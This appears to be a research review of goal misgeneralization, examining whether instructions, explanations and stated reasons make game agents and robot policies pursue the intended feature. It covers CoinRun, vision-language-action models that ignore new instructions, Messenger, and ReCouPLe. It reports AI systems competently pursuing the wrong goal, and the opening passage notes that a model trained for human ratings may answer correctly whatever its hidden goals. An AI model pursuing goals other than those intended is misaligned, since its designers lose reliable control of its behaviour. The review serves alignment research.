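Pretrained language models are the hardest case for sceptics, because their training data includes words like "coin" in countless contexts. Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, argued that an AI trained on pictures of smiles might also count a tiny molecular smiley face as a smile. The pictures fit either classification, and which one the AI learns depends on how it generalizes from them. Years later a critic asked a language model about this case, and it answered correctly. The critic concluded that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about what networks learn from limited data. A defender replied that a model trained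 to get high ratings from people would give the right answer whatever other goals it had.

AI safety researchers had a similar argument in 2022 about whether a model that can state a causal fact will act on it. One side expected models trained to predict a fixed body of data to suffer from causal confusion, like the car with the brake light. Suppose people wear shorts and buy ice cream on sunny days, but the data doesn't record the weather. Wearing shorts then predicts buying ice cream, but a model trying to sell ice cream wouldn't sell any more by persuading people to wear shorts. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the strength of the correlation depends on how sunny the recorded places were.

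The main reply was that the training text explains causality. It contains general lessons, such as that correlation isn't causation, and particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides. A model that had learned these could reasonably guess the effects of its own actions, and a little reinforcement learning would improve those guesses. People, too, learn most of their science from books rather than from experiments.

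The other side agreed that models would learn to talk about causes this way. It found it plausible that they would also reason with that knowledge when making predictions or choices, but doubted it. Its biggest open question was whether further training can override correlations learned in pretraining. One commenter pointed to image networks that had learned the reliable features but didn't use them until researchers retrained the last layer. That is encouraging about what pretraining teaches, but it also means a model can learn a feature without relying on it.

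Another example from the same debate involves the image generator DALL-E 2. Given the prompt "a green stop sign in a field of red flowers", it drew a red sign in eight pictures out of ten. Stop signs are nearly always red, and the prompt also contained the word "red". A commenter blamed the training of CLIP, the component that matches pictures with captions. CLIP was trained mostly to distinguish a picture's own caption from captions of quite different pictures, which rarely required identifying which object was green. On this account, training on closely matched captions would fix the problem.

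Later work partly supports both sides. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that agents trained only on recorded behaviour can sometimes generalize despite confounds, particularly when explanations accompany the recordings. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents in text-based grid worlds. The models often represented the relevant facts more reliably than they acted on them. But when the experimenters began a model's written reasoning with an opening taken from another decision, the model's action tended to follow that opening.

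*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) reports that the gap between knowing and doing was the largest source of error for every strong system it tested. One system read the state of a simulated household almost perfectly, but telling it the next sub-goal still raised its score by 16 points. No amount of extra facts raised it as much. Much of this gap is a failure of capability rather than a wrong goal. The paper attributes it to failures to combine facts, distraction by irrelevant cues, and poor choice of the next step. Only the distraction resembles reliance on a spurious feature.

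### When language should help

Proponents of the conditional view accept the regress and the lemma but use them to identify what must be done right. They hold that language reduces goal misgeneralization when the words add information about which feature matters and training forces the agent to use that information. The instruction "the big red cube" doesn't meet the first condition because it leaves open whether size or color matters. "The larger cube" identifies size, but it doesn't meet the second condition if it is repeated in every episode and the policy can ignore it.

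In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) designed a method to meet both conditions. They note that giving a reward model an instruction as input doesn't by itself stop it from exploiting spurious correlations. A language model therefore reads the instruction and marks which parts of the robot's situation are irrelevant. Training then adds random noise to each irrelevant part and penalizes the reward model if its score changes.

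The cube example shows why this can work. The robot scores each cube as a × size + b × colour, and training requires only that a + b be positive. Suppose the instruction is "pick up the larger cube", so the language model marks colour as irrelevant. Adding noise e to the colour changes the score by b × e. With e spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is proportional to |b|/2, which is zero only if b is zero. Since a + b must be positive, a is then positive, and the robot picks the large blue cube in the separating test. The noise in effect adds the situations missing from training, in which colour varies while size stays the same.

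In experiments with a robot arm handing over a mug, the method did up to 15% better than earlier language-conditioned methods and needed up to 4.7 times less data. But the reward model received the robot's situation as 19 numbers giving the positions and rotations of the gripper, the objects and a person. Engineers had already separated those quantities and described them to the language model, so the regress barely arose. A camera image has no single number for "colour" that the method could add noise to.

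Language can also help without entering the reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot works out which feature a person's demonstrations leave unclear and asks about it in words. The person answers by guiding the arm through another demonstration, so the question adds information by prompting the missing example.

The conditional view risks being trivial, since anyone can explain a failure afterwards by saying that the agent wasn't forced to use the words. To make the view testable, its proponents have to specify, before the separating test, what the words add and what the agent would lose in training by ignoring them.

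### Where the three views disagree

The views differ on five points that experiments can test, and one agent's results could support the optimists on one point and the sceptics on another. For example, the agent might understand "coin" perfectly in every new level and still run to the wall.

| Point in dispute | Optimistic view | Sceptical view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do agents use their instructions? | Yes, if they plan from them | Only as far as reward in training requires | Yes, if instructions vary and ignoring them costs reward |
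| Do explanations select the feature an agent pursues? | Yes, by naming it | No, if the explanation's words are confounded too | Yes, if training penalizes reliance on other features |
| Do concept bottlenecks hold? | Yes, since decisions use only the named concepts | No, other features leak through | Yes, if training separates the concepts and limits leakage |
| Do word meanings carry over to new settings? | Yes, because pretraining supplies the concepts | No, words keep the confounds of their examples | Yes, if the examples separated the possible meanings |
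| Does written text govern behaviour? | Yes, so changing the text changes the action | Not reliably, since text and action can have separate causes | Yes, if the action has to depend on the text |

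## Do agents trained with instructions use them?

In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate expert CoinRun players on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent also received the sentence "The goal is to collect the coin." When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often failed to collect it. Every demonstration came with the same sentence, so the agent could ignore it and still learn to imitate the experts.

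### Turning the instruction into a running score

Kim and colleagues put the failure down to something slightly different. The policy receives the same representation of the sentence at every moment, whatever is on the screen, so the sentence gives no sign of whether the agent is nearing the coin or has run past it. Their remedy compares the sentence with each new image. It uses CLIP, the pretrained model that matches pictures with captions in DALL-E 2. CLIP turns images and text into vectors that lie close together when the text fits the image. The method has four steps:

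1. For each frame of a demonstration, compute the similarity between the frame's vector and the instruction's vector. This is the frame's score.
2. At each frame, add up the scores from there to the end of the demonstration. This sum is the return.
3. Train the policy to predict the expert's next action from the recent frames and the return. In the game experiments, the policy also has to predict the return itself.
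4. In a new level, start from a high target return and update it with the score of each frame the agent sees.

In a second version, the group adapted CLIP to the game by adding small trainable layers. One training objective made the scores change smoothly as a demonstration approached its goal. The other had the network predict the expert's action from two consecutive frames, which discourages the network from using irrelevant details such as the background.

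| Test | Comparison agent | Score from original CLIP | Score from adapted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, with a blue gem at a random spot instead of the coin | 64.0% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Maze with the target and two distractors | 21.2% | 33.3% | 38.4% |
| Robot arm lifting a cup from a new part of the table | 20.4% | about the same | 50.9% |

The first two rows give success relative to an expert trained in the test environment, and the last gives plain success rates. The comparison agent received the instruction as ordinary text in the games but received no text in the cup task, so the cup task row doesn't compare two ways of using language.

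The gem test is also easier than it sounds, because the gem replaces the coin and the agent never has to choose between them. An agent that only runs right will often reach the gem, as Armstrong and colleagues' crude policy did with the moved coin. The maze requires a choice between a red diagonal line, a red straight line and a yellow gem. An agent that always reached one of the three at random would be right a third of the time, so a success rate of 38.4% is weak evidence that the agent picked out the object in its instruction.

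The improvement may not come mainly from language. Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a smaller encoder trained from scratch, and the agent scored 32.5% and 37.6% on two maze tests, close to the 36.1% and 41.0% it scored with adapted CLIP. An encoder that has seen only one sentence per task can learn to recognise progress towards the end of a demonstration, but it has no obvious way to learn that "cheese" means the cheese and not the corner where the cheese always is.

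That comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the agent with the new encoder had barely learned the mazes. Its training scores were 18.9% and 22.5%, against 75.5% and 64.2% with CLIP. The CoinRun results are more informative. The agent with the new encoder scored 77.1% in training and 62.5% with the coin moved, and the agent with CLIP scored 90.3% and 72.4%, so both kept about 80% of their training score. CLIP's knowledge of words and pictures improved the agent's scores, but it didn't visibly reduce the share of performance lost when the coin moved.

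Another comparison by the group suggests that the running score matters more than the words. Agents given a picture of the goal instead of a sentence also did better when the picture was turned into a running score, and the text version did about as well. When the group computed the score from an irrelevant sentence about a conference venue, performance fell in both training and test, so the policy does use the score. But an irrelevant sentence also gives a poor measure of progress, so this doesn't show that the agent goes where the words direct it. A cleaner test would put a coin and a gem in the same level and change only the sentence.

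Even the score had an effect only when the agent also had to predict the return. Without this requirement, the agent reached 56.3% on the moved-coin test with either the original or the adapted CLIP. With it, the agent reached 63.3% with the original CLIP and 72.4% with the adapted one.

### Why training leaves instructions unused

Information theory gives a limit on how much training can gain from an instruction. Suppose a policy already sees the scene. The value of the instruction is the amount by which it reduces the remaining uncertainty about the right action:

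I(action; instruction | scene) = H(action | scene) − H(action | scene, instruction).

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity is also the amount by which seeing the action reduces uncertainty about the instruction:

I(action; instruction | scene) = H(instruction | scene) − H(instruction | scene, action).

The last term can't be negative, which gives the bound

I(action; instruction | scene) ≤ H(instruction | scene).

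If the scene already gives the instruction away, the instruction can't help to predict the action.

If every scene in a dataset has only one task, the instruction adds no information. For example, if the instruction is "open the drawer" whenever a drawer is in view, it has probability 1 given the scene, and its entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. If each scene instead has two equally likely tasks, such as "put the bowl in the drawer" and "put the bowl on the stove", the entropy is −½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit. The instruction still adds nothing while the arm is picking up the bowl, because both tasks require the same movement. Once the tasks require different movements, the instruction provides the full bit of information about which one to make, and a policy without it would go the wrong way half the time.

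A little variety in a scene's tasks adds little entropy. If 99% of the episodes have one task and 1% have another, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) connects this bound to training. Robot policies commonly learn to give high probability to the expert's actions, with a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The best policy without instructions then has a higher average penalty than the best policy with them, by exactly the mutual information above. When the scene nearly determines the instruction, ignoring the words barely raises the penalty, and a policy that ignores them is simpler to learn.

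To see how common this is, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the instruction from a single video frame. For ten tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, the remaining uncertainty about the instruction was 0.0000000016. For their own dataset, which has 75 instructions and randomly chosen objects, it was 0.072. If all 75 instructions had been equally likely in every frame, it would have been at least 4.3. The uncertainty may be low partly because the arm is already moving toward its target in many frames.

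Merging datasets doesn't necessarily prevent such shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes them to a lack of variety within each dataset and large differences between datasets. If one lab records only drawers and another only bottles, each scene in the merged data still has its own task.

The bound concerns the data and doesn't determine what a network learns. When each scene has only one task, a policy that follows the instruction and a policy that ignores it have the same training loss, so the network's design and pretraining can favor either one. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore overstates the case when it says that a near-zero bound theoretically prevents a model from learning to depend on the instruction beyond what the scene already supplies.

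### Robots that need no instruction

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy, usually built on a pretrained vision-language model, that maps images and an instruction to movements. Lian and colleagues trained the same model with and without instructions. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the version trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with them.

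In LIBERO, the model needed instructions mainly when several tasks shared a scene. In three of the four groups of tasks, each scene has a single task, and the model succeeded in 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% of attempts with instructions and 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% without them. In the fourth group, where several tasks share the same scene, success fell from 97.4% with instructions to 9.8% without them, as expected from the bound.

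The group's third test used recordings of real robots in varied surroundings. The model trained without instructions reached a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model trained with them. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the first is more than 50% higher. In simulated scenes that looked different from the recordings, the model trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the model trained with them succeeded 55.2% of the time.

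These models never received instructions, so their success shows that the tasks could be done without instructions, but not that a normally trained model ignores them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested that directly by removing the instruction from models trained with one. On LIBERO, the average success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available model, fell from 97.1% to 69.1%. The rate for π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 96.9% to 51.7%, and the rate for its predecessor, π0, fell from 94.2% to 18.5%.

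To distinguish following an instruction from repeating a trained task, they then kept the familiar scenes but gave 50 new instructions. The robot could physically carry out all of them, such as moving an object that had only been part of the background. π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of attempts and completed the new task in 13.2%. In 60.9% it completed the old training task instead. OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 0.4% and the old one in 78.6%. π0, which had done badly without words, still completed the old task in 45.0% and the new one in 9.6%. Evidently, a robot can need an instruction to act and still fail to follow a new one.

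The robots performed the old task competently, but under Shah and colleagues' definition, their failures on the new task count as goal misgeneralization only if they were capable of that task too. In one group of tasks, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robot had learned to handle in that scene and left the new instruction unchanged. Average success across the three models rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. So in a substantial share of the failures, the robot could have followed the instruction but went for the familiar object. Many of the remaining failures may be due to a lack of skill.

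Instructions do affect what happens inside these models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5 and another recent model, GR00T N1.7, both responded strongly to an empty instruction and to words for directions, but comparatively little to a rephrased instruction or one that named an object not in the scene. A weak response to rephrasing is desirable, but a weak response to a missing object suggests that the models don't check the scene for the object named. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Jiang et al. (2026) distinguish this failure to use the object's name from cases where the robot responds to the name but goes to the place it associates with it.

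### Making agents read a manual

The most direct remedy is to pair the same scene with different texts. *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) does this in a game called Messenger. The agent moves around a small grid, collects a message from one character and takes it to another while avoiding an enemy. A short manual gives each character's role in sentences written by crowdworkers. The mage may be the goal in one game and the enemy in the next. Two games can look identical and differ only in the manual, so an agent that doesn't read it has to guess the roles.

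The agent also has to work out which symbol on the grid is the mage, using only the reward. Some characters, such as the mage, the sword and the orb, always appear together, and the manual mentions all of them, so the agent can't tell them apart by counting which words accompany which symbols. But if the mage has the message, according to the manual, and the agent gets the message by walking up to a particular symbol, that symbol must be the mage. The CoinRun levels lacked experiences like this, which distinguish things that always appear together.

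Hanjie and colleagues' model, EMMA, matches each symbol to the sentence that describes it, then replaces the symbol with a summary of that sentence before choosing a move. The policy can therefore learn one rule for all characters, such as going to whoever has the message. In the test games, the message and the goal belonged to characters that had never had those roles in training. EMMA won 85% of test games in each of the first two stages.

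Another model, txt2π, read the whole manual as a single string, with no such matching step. It won 98% and 94% of the training games in those stages, but only 2.5% and 0.3% of the test games. Random moves won 7.8% and 2.1% of the training games, so txt2π probably did worse than chance on the test games. That would make sense if it was competently pursuing characters according to their old roles, and Hanjie and colleagues do attribute the failure to overfitting to those roles. Varied pairings had forced txt2π to use the manual, since it could hardly have won so many training games otherwise, but it hadn't learned a rule that worked for new combinations.

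EMMA had limits too. In the third stage, a game may contain two mages, one chasing the agent and one fleeing, and the manual distinguishes them only by how they move. EMMA won 10% of these test games, while expert human players won 84%. When Hanjie and colleagues gave a version of the model the correct match between sentences and characters, it won 80%. So the agent could play the game but couldn't connect words such as "fleeing" to what it saw.

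### Training robots to depend on the words

Lian and colleagues recommend that people collecting robot data favour scenes with several possible tasks. But collecting new data is expensive, and laboratories already hold large collections in which the task can be inferred from the scene alone. Most remedies from 2025 and 2026 therefore change how a model learns from existing data, or how engineers use the model after training.

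BayesVLA, the method of Xu and colleagues, splits the policy into two factors:

p(action | scene, instruction) ∝ p(action | scene) × L(instruction | scene, action).

The first factor proposes movements that make sense in the scene, and the second measures how well each movement fits the instruction. Suppose training has made the robot favour a red cube, so the first factor gives 0.8 to taking the red cube and 0.2 to taking a blue one. The instruction is "take the blue cube", and the second factor gives 0.05 to red and 0.95 to blue. The products are 0.04 and 0.19, so the robot takes the blue cube about 83% of the time. If the second factor favours blue only slightly, giving 0.4 to red and 0.6 to blue, the products are 0.32 and 0.12, and the robot usually takes the red cube.

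Xu and colleagues train the first factor without language, freeze it, and then train the second on different data. Since the vision-only part can't improve after that, the second stage should have to use the words to reduce the remaining error. This works only if some error remains. If every scene has one task, the first stage can already predict the right movement, and the bound applies to the second stage as much as to ordinary training.

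The results fit that limitation. The group used LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO, to test instructions that name a different object in a familiar scene. BayesVLA succeeded in 10% of attempts, π0.5 in 1%, and OpenVLA and π0 in none. In the group's more varied dataset, BayesVLA succeeded in 84% of attempts with familiar objects and 56% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 48% and 38% for π0.5. Some of that advantage is unrelated to language, because it comes from a pretrained model that proposes grasps.

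LangForce changes the training objective instead. It adds a reward for actions that make the instruction easier to guess:

log p(instruction | scene, action) − log p(instruction | scene).

When two tasks are equally likely, a movement that reveals the task raises the probability of the instruction from ½ to 1 and scores 1 bit, while a movement that fits both tasks scores zero. The method estimates these scores by running the network twice, changing where the instruction is placed so that the part that prepares the action has access to it in only one run. If each scene had only one task and the probabilities were exact, every movement would score zero.

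LangForce succeeded 66.5% of the time in the simulated scenes where the ordinary model had succeeded 55.2% of the time. The new reward accounts for only part of this gain, since success was 61.3% with the two runs but without the reward. When Lian and colleagues trained the ordinary model to guess the instruction from the scene alone, it reached only 56.9%, so practice with language helps the robot little unless the language is tied to the action. They also trained a real robot arm to pick up four kinds of vegetable in the same scene, so that it needed the instruction to choose between them. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts and the ordinary model in 71.

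Fang and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual action guidance, leaves the trained model as it is. It computes one movement with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

final movement = movement without words + ω × (movement with words − movement without words).

Suppose the named object is on the left, but the arm would move 10 cm to the right without words and 6 cm to the right with them. With ω = 3, the final movement is 10 + 3 × (6 − 10) = −2, or 2 cm to the left. The method raised π0.5's success rate on the 50 new instructions from 13.2% to 16.8%, and to 21.7% with a separate vision-only model trained to supply the movement without words. The method can only amplify an influence that the words already have. OpenVLA-OFT, which had almost entirely ignored the new instructions, went from 0.4% to 0.9%, or to 2.1% with the separate model.

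Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, attribute the problem to how training starts. In many robot models, a separate network called the action expert turns the vision-language model's features into movements. It starts with random weights and quickly learns to rely on visual features. The training signals it passes back then damage the vision-language model's understanding of language. APT first trains the action expert on images and movements alone, with the vision-language model frozen. It then adds the instruction and trains the whole system. Unlike BayesVLA, APT doesn't freeze what it learned in the first stage.

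The APT experiments also compare several of these models on LIBERO-PRO, using two tests that call for different abilities. One names a different object in the same scene. The other keeps the instruction but swaps the positions of objects. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the success rates were:

| Model | New object named | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 1% | 21% |
| LangForce | 21% | 7% |
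| APT | 28% | 27% |

LangForce responded to new instructions far more often than π0.5 did, but did worse when the objects moved. The APT paper suggests that pushing a model to depend on words can make it neglect visual information it needs. That is a drawback of this remedy, because following "pick up the bowl" requires both understanding "bowl" and seeing where the bowl is. APT did better on both tests but still failed in nearly three quarters of attempts.

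In a controlled comparison on a pick-and-place task with unfamiliar objects, the same design succeeded 56% of the time without the first training stage and 84% with it. With a real robot and unfamiliar objects, APT succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts and π0.5 in 11.

### Scrubbing the cue from the image

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest test of whether an agent follows its instruction or a visual cue that accompanied it in training. They recorded two LIBERO tasks, each from its own camera angle, so that the angle always matched the instruction during training. When they then swapped the angles, π0 attempted the task associated with the camera angle in 99% of episodes and never completed the instructed task.

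Their remedy, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the visual features. Training improves the classifier while also changing the visual features to make the task harder to predict. Because the visual signs of the task keep changing and the instruction remains reliable, the policy learns to rely on the instruction. With scrubbing, π0 never followed the camera angle and completed the instructed task in 48% of the swapped episodes. Its success rate in ordinary episodes barely changed, from 70% to 69%.

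A new classifier trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the visual features, so the policy still had access to the cue but had stopped acting on it. Directing the model's attention to the text is also not enough. When Gerigk and colleagues penalised attention to the image, the measured influence of language on the model's internal action features rose above 90%, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of the swapped episodes.

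The method also worked on a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. In training, the colour of the cup and a towel in the background both indicated the correct side. When these cues were swapped, one small model followed them in every episode before scrubbing. After scrubbing, it followed them in none and succeeded every time, though this result comes from a single training run. In the simulated tests, scrubbing failed in one of π0.5's three runs, which still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. π0.5's average success in ordinary episodes also fell from 66% to 45%.

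The group found large differences between models trained on the same data. SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π0, never followed the camera angle, even without scrubbing. It completed the instructed task in only 10% of the swapped episodes, and its failures had some other cause. But replacing its vision-language model made it follow the camera angle. This is direct evidence that the data alone don't determine whether a policy uses its instructions.

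Scrubbing requires a label for each task, and Gerigk and colleagues have tried it only with pairs of tasks. The scrubbing strength also has to be set for each model. They chose it partly by checking success in the swapped episodes, and they say that choosing it from ordinary episodes alone is an open problem.

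## Can explanations given in training decide which feature an agent pursues?

An explanation can name the feature that made a choice right, which a reward can't do when several features always occur together. *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such explanations change what an agent pursues. The agent moved around a small two-dimensional room containing four objects and earned a reward for walking onto the odd one out.

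During training, the target differed from the other three objects in colour, shape and texture, as a red striped triangle might among three green checked squares. An agent could earn full reward by attending to any one of these properties. In the test that separated the properties, one object had an unusual colour, another an unusual shape and a third an unusual texture, while the fourth had nothing unusual.

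Some agents also had to predict explanations, which a program generated during training. Each group's explanations mentioned only one property. For example, an agent in the texture group had to output the texture of any object it stood next to. After choosing an object, it had to output the reason the choice was right or wrong, such as that the object was the only striped one.

| Property | Agents that chose by it without explanations | Agents that chose by it when explanations named it |
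|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The percentages are shares of test choices, averaged over three training runs. The standard deviation between runs was at most 7.6 points, far smaller than any of the three effects.

### Why predicting an explanation changes the choice

The agents learned to predict the explanations and never received them as input. A single network used the same internal features to choose the next move and to predict the words, and training adjusted those features to make the predicted words more accurate. Machine learning researchers call this kind of prediction an auxiliary task, and the agent can stop doing it after training.

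*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when reward is sparse, an agent's internal features tend to capture only what predicts reward. An agent that can succeed by colour alone may therefore never learn to represent shape. If it also has to name shapes, its network needs features for them, and the part that chooses actions can use those features too.

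But this training doesn't require the agent to choose by shape. An agent could name every shape correctly and still go to the object with the odd colour, without losing reward or making prediction errors. As in Friedl and colleagues' lemma, the same goals fit the training situations with or without explanations. The explanations seem to have changed which of those goals was easiest to learn. This is a larger effect than the conditional view predicted, because training didn't penalize reliance on colour.

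The sceptics' objection about word meanings didn't apply here. The target was always unique in colour, shape and texture, but these varied independently from episode to episode, across 19 colours, 11 shapes and 6 textures. A triangle could be red in one episode and blue in the next, which gave the network enough evidence to learn what "triangle" meant. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test what happens if every triangle is red. The network could then predict the word from the colour, and explanations about shape might teach it to follow colour.

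The result also shows that the feature an agent pursues can depend heavily on whoever writes the explanations. All three groups earned reward in the same way, so the reward did not make one explanation more correct than another. Agents that predicted explanations about colour followed colour 95.5% of the time, which would have been wrong if the designers had wanted them to follow shape. A mistaken explanation would presumably steer an agent as well as a correct one, and a mistaken explanation about colour would also reinforce a preference the agent already had.

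### Which explanations help

Most of Lampinen and colleagues' other experiments used a harder task without the confound. The target was unique in only one property, which changed between episodes, and the other properties came in pairs. In the two-dimensional room, agents succeeded 91.3% of the time with explanations and 61.9% without them. In a three-dimensional room, they succeeded 92.7% of the time with explanations and 29.5% without them. Picking an object at random would succeed 25% of the time. In the two-dimensional room, agents without explanations learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but hardly learned to use shape or texture. The reward in this task penalized such shortcuts, so this was a failure to learn, not goal misgeneralization.

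The group used this task to find out what made the explanations useful. Giving agents the explanations as input didn't help. Agents that both received and predicted the explanations did worse than agents that only predicted them, presumably because they could copy the words without learning anything about the objects. The group suggests that an agent can ignore an input more easily than something it has to predict. That fits the CoinRun result, in which agents that received a sentence about the coin often failed to collect it.

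Teaching the same words through instructions didn't work either. In half of the episodes, the agent received a word such as "red" and earned reward for choosing the matching object. This didn't noticeably help agents learn the odd-one-out task faster, although the group trained only two agents in each version.

The content of the explanations also mattered. Explanations drawn at random from all possible rooms didn't help, so the benefit didn't come merely from practice at predicting text. Agents learned much more slowly when the explanations fitted the room but not what the agent was doing.

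Agents in the two-dimensional room also had to reconstruct the whole image they saw, whether or not they were given explanations. An image contains far more information than a sentence about one object, but reconstructing it wasn't enough for agents to learn the task. This is evidence against judging a training signal by how many bits it carries, as in the entropy argument. The explanations helped because they picked out the few properties that mattered for the task.

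In another experiment, agents had to find out for themselves which one property was relevant in each episode. In each of three practice trials, the agent could use a magic wand to change one object's colour, shape or texture, then choose an object and see whether it earned a reward. The fourth trial was a separating test with a reward ten times as large. Agents that had predicted explanations in training passed this test 96.9% of the time after easy practice trials and 90.5% after hard ones. Agents trained without explanations passed about 24% of the time after either kind.

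These agents could resolve the ambiguity by intervening, as de Haan and colleagues proposed for causal confusion. But this strategy needs practice trials that separate the properties and give reliable rewards. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* reports that agents can also learn to experiment by imitating an expert, and then discover causal links that never appeared in training. In the paper's more complex environment, explanations helped agents learn this way.

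Lampinen and colleagues' agents started with no knowledge of language and learned a small vocabulary from a great many similar explanations. People are unlikely to write that many by hand, and the explanations people write don't always name the right property.

### Making a preference rest on its stated reason

ReCouPLe, which Minjune Hwang and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, splits a reward into a part aligned with the annotator's stated reason and a remainder. In the main experiments, a robot always had to handle the larger of two cubes, and the reason was always "the cube is larger". A program supplied both the preferences and the reasons.

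A neural network learns to represent each recorded movement as a vector φ. If θ is the language model's vector for the task description and ψ its vector for the reason, the reward for the movement is the dot product φ · θ, and φ splits into

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits the same way, into φ∥ · θ (the part along the reason) and φ⊥ · θ (the remainder). The part along the reason has to predict the preference by itself, and the stricter variant penalizes any difference between the two movements' remainders.

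For example, let the reason be ψ = (1, 0) and the task be θ = (0.8, 0.6). In training, the preferred movement picks up a large red cube and the other picks up a small blue one. Suppose the network initially represents redness in the second coordinate and ignores size.

| Stage | Movement | φ | Part along the reason | Remainder | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | picks large red cube | (1, 3) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
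| Before | picks small blue cube | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| After | picks large red cube | (3, 1) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| After | picks small blue cube | (1, 1) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

A reward model turns a difference d between two rewards into a probability of preference, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Before this training, the total rewards differ by 1.2, which gives the correct preference a probability of 77%. An ordinary reward model would be well on its way to fitting the data. But the parts along the reason are equal, so on their own they give the correct preference only 50%. The remainders differ by 1.2, which adds a penalty of 1.2² = 1.44. After training, the parts along the reason differ by 1.6 and give the correct preference 83%, while the remainders are equal. (The example leaves out the term that limits how much of the reward the reason can account for.)

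The network could still produce these numbers by using the first coordinate for redness instead of size. It would then give a large blue cube (1, 1) and a small red one (3, 1), and the robot would prefer the wrong cube. If every comparison comes from this one task, nothing in the data rules this out.

When tasks share a reason, examples from one can settle an ambiguity in another. In the experiments, the larger cube was always red when the robot had to pick it up and always blue when the robot had to push it. A network that represented redness along the direction for "the cube is larger" would therefore get the pushing task wrong. A network could still learn the combined rule "red when picking up and blue when pushing", but that rule is more complicated than "larger".

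The group tested this by swapping the colours. The percentages below are the share of picking-task comparisons in which a reward model trained on images scored the movement with the larger cube higher.

| Training method | Two tasks | Four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Reasons as an extra training target | 29.0% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe, looser variant | 43.3% | 96.0% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter variant | 70.7% | 96.0% |

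Guessing would score 50%, so the 16.7% in the top row means the reward model usually followed colour. It scored 87.0% when the colours matched those in training. Its task description already mentioned "the larger cube", so stating the right goal there evidently did not stop the model from learning the wrong feature.

Every method did better with four tasks than with two. The extra tasks were placing the larger cube in a bin and pulling it. The larger cube was blue in the placing task and red in the pulling task. A rule based on colour then has to list the correct colour for each of the four tasks, while "larger" covers them all. The four-task models also had twice as many comparisons, so variety may not explain the whole improvement. Even without reasons, accuracy on the picking task rose by more than 36 points, but only to about chance.

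The pattern was less clear when the reward model received the cubes' colours, sizes and positions as numbers. When the number of tasks rose from two to four, the stricter variant's accuracy on the picking task fell from 82.0% to 77.3%, while accuracy without reasons rose from 60.0% to 70.7%. On the pulling task, the stricter variant scored 86.0%, below the method without reasons (90.7%) and the one with reasons as an extra target (91.3%). The looser variant was often no better than the methods it was meant to improve on. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

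Removing the penalty on the remainder from the two-task version with numerical inputs lowered average accuracy from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71.0% for the method without reasons. So naming the feature did little unless training also discouraged the model from using other features, as the conditional view predicts.

That seems to conflict with Lampinen and colleagues' result, since their agents needed no such penalty. One difference is that their explanations changed with the objects, so an agent had to recognize a triangle to predict "triangle". The explanation "the cube is larger" was the same in every comparison, so it didn't train the reward model to recognize size.

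In a further test, the misleading feature was the colour of the background. The robot had to push a puck, sometimes past a wall. In one task, the background was blue in every preferred movement and grey in the others, and in the other task the colours were reversed. When the group swapped the backgrounds, a reward model trained on both tasks without reasons scored 36.7% and 22.7%. The looser variant of ReCouPLe scored 79.3% and 90.0%, and the stricter one scored 71.3% and 76.0%. Here the reasons varied and each covered only part of what made a movement better, so it made sense to let what the reason left out also affect the reward.

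People phrase reasons in different ways and often don't give any. With numerical inputs and two tasks, replacing the single reason with 16 phrasings raised the stricter variant's accuracy on the picking task from 82.0% to 86.7%, even though some phrasings mentioned colour, such as "red cube is larger". With reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, it still scored 78.3%. These results are encouraging, but all the tests were in simulation, and the program that wrote the reasons always had access to the real one. A person asked why they preferred a movement might give the wrong reason, such as "because it took the red one".

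### Penalizing what the instruction leaves out

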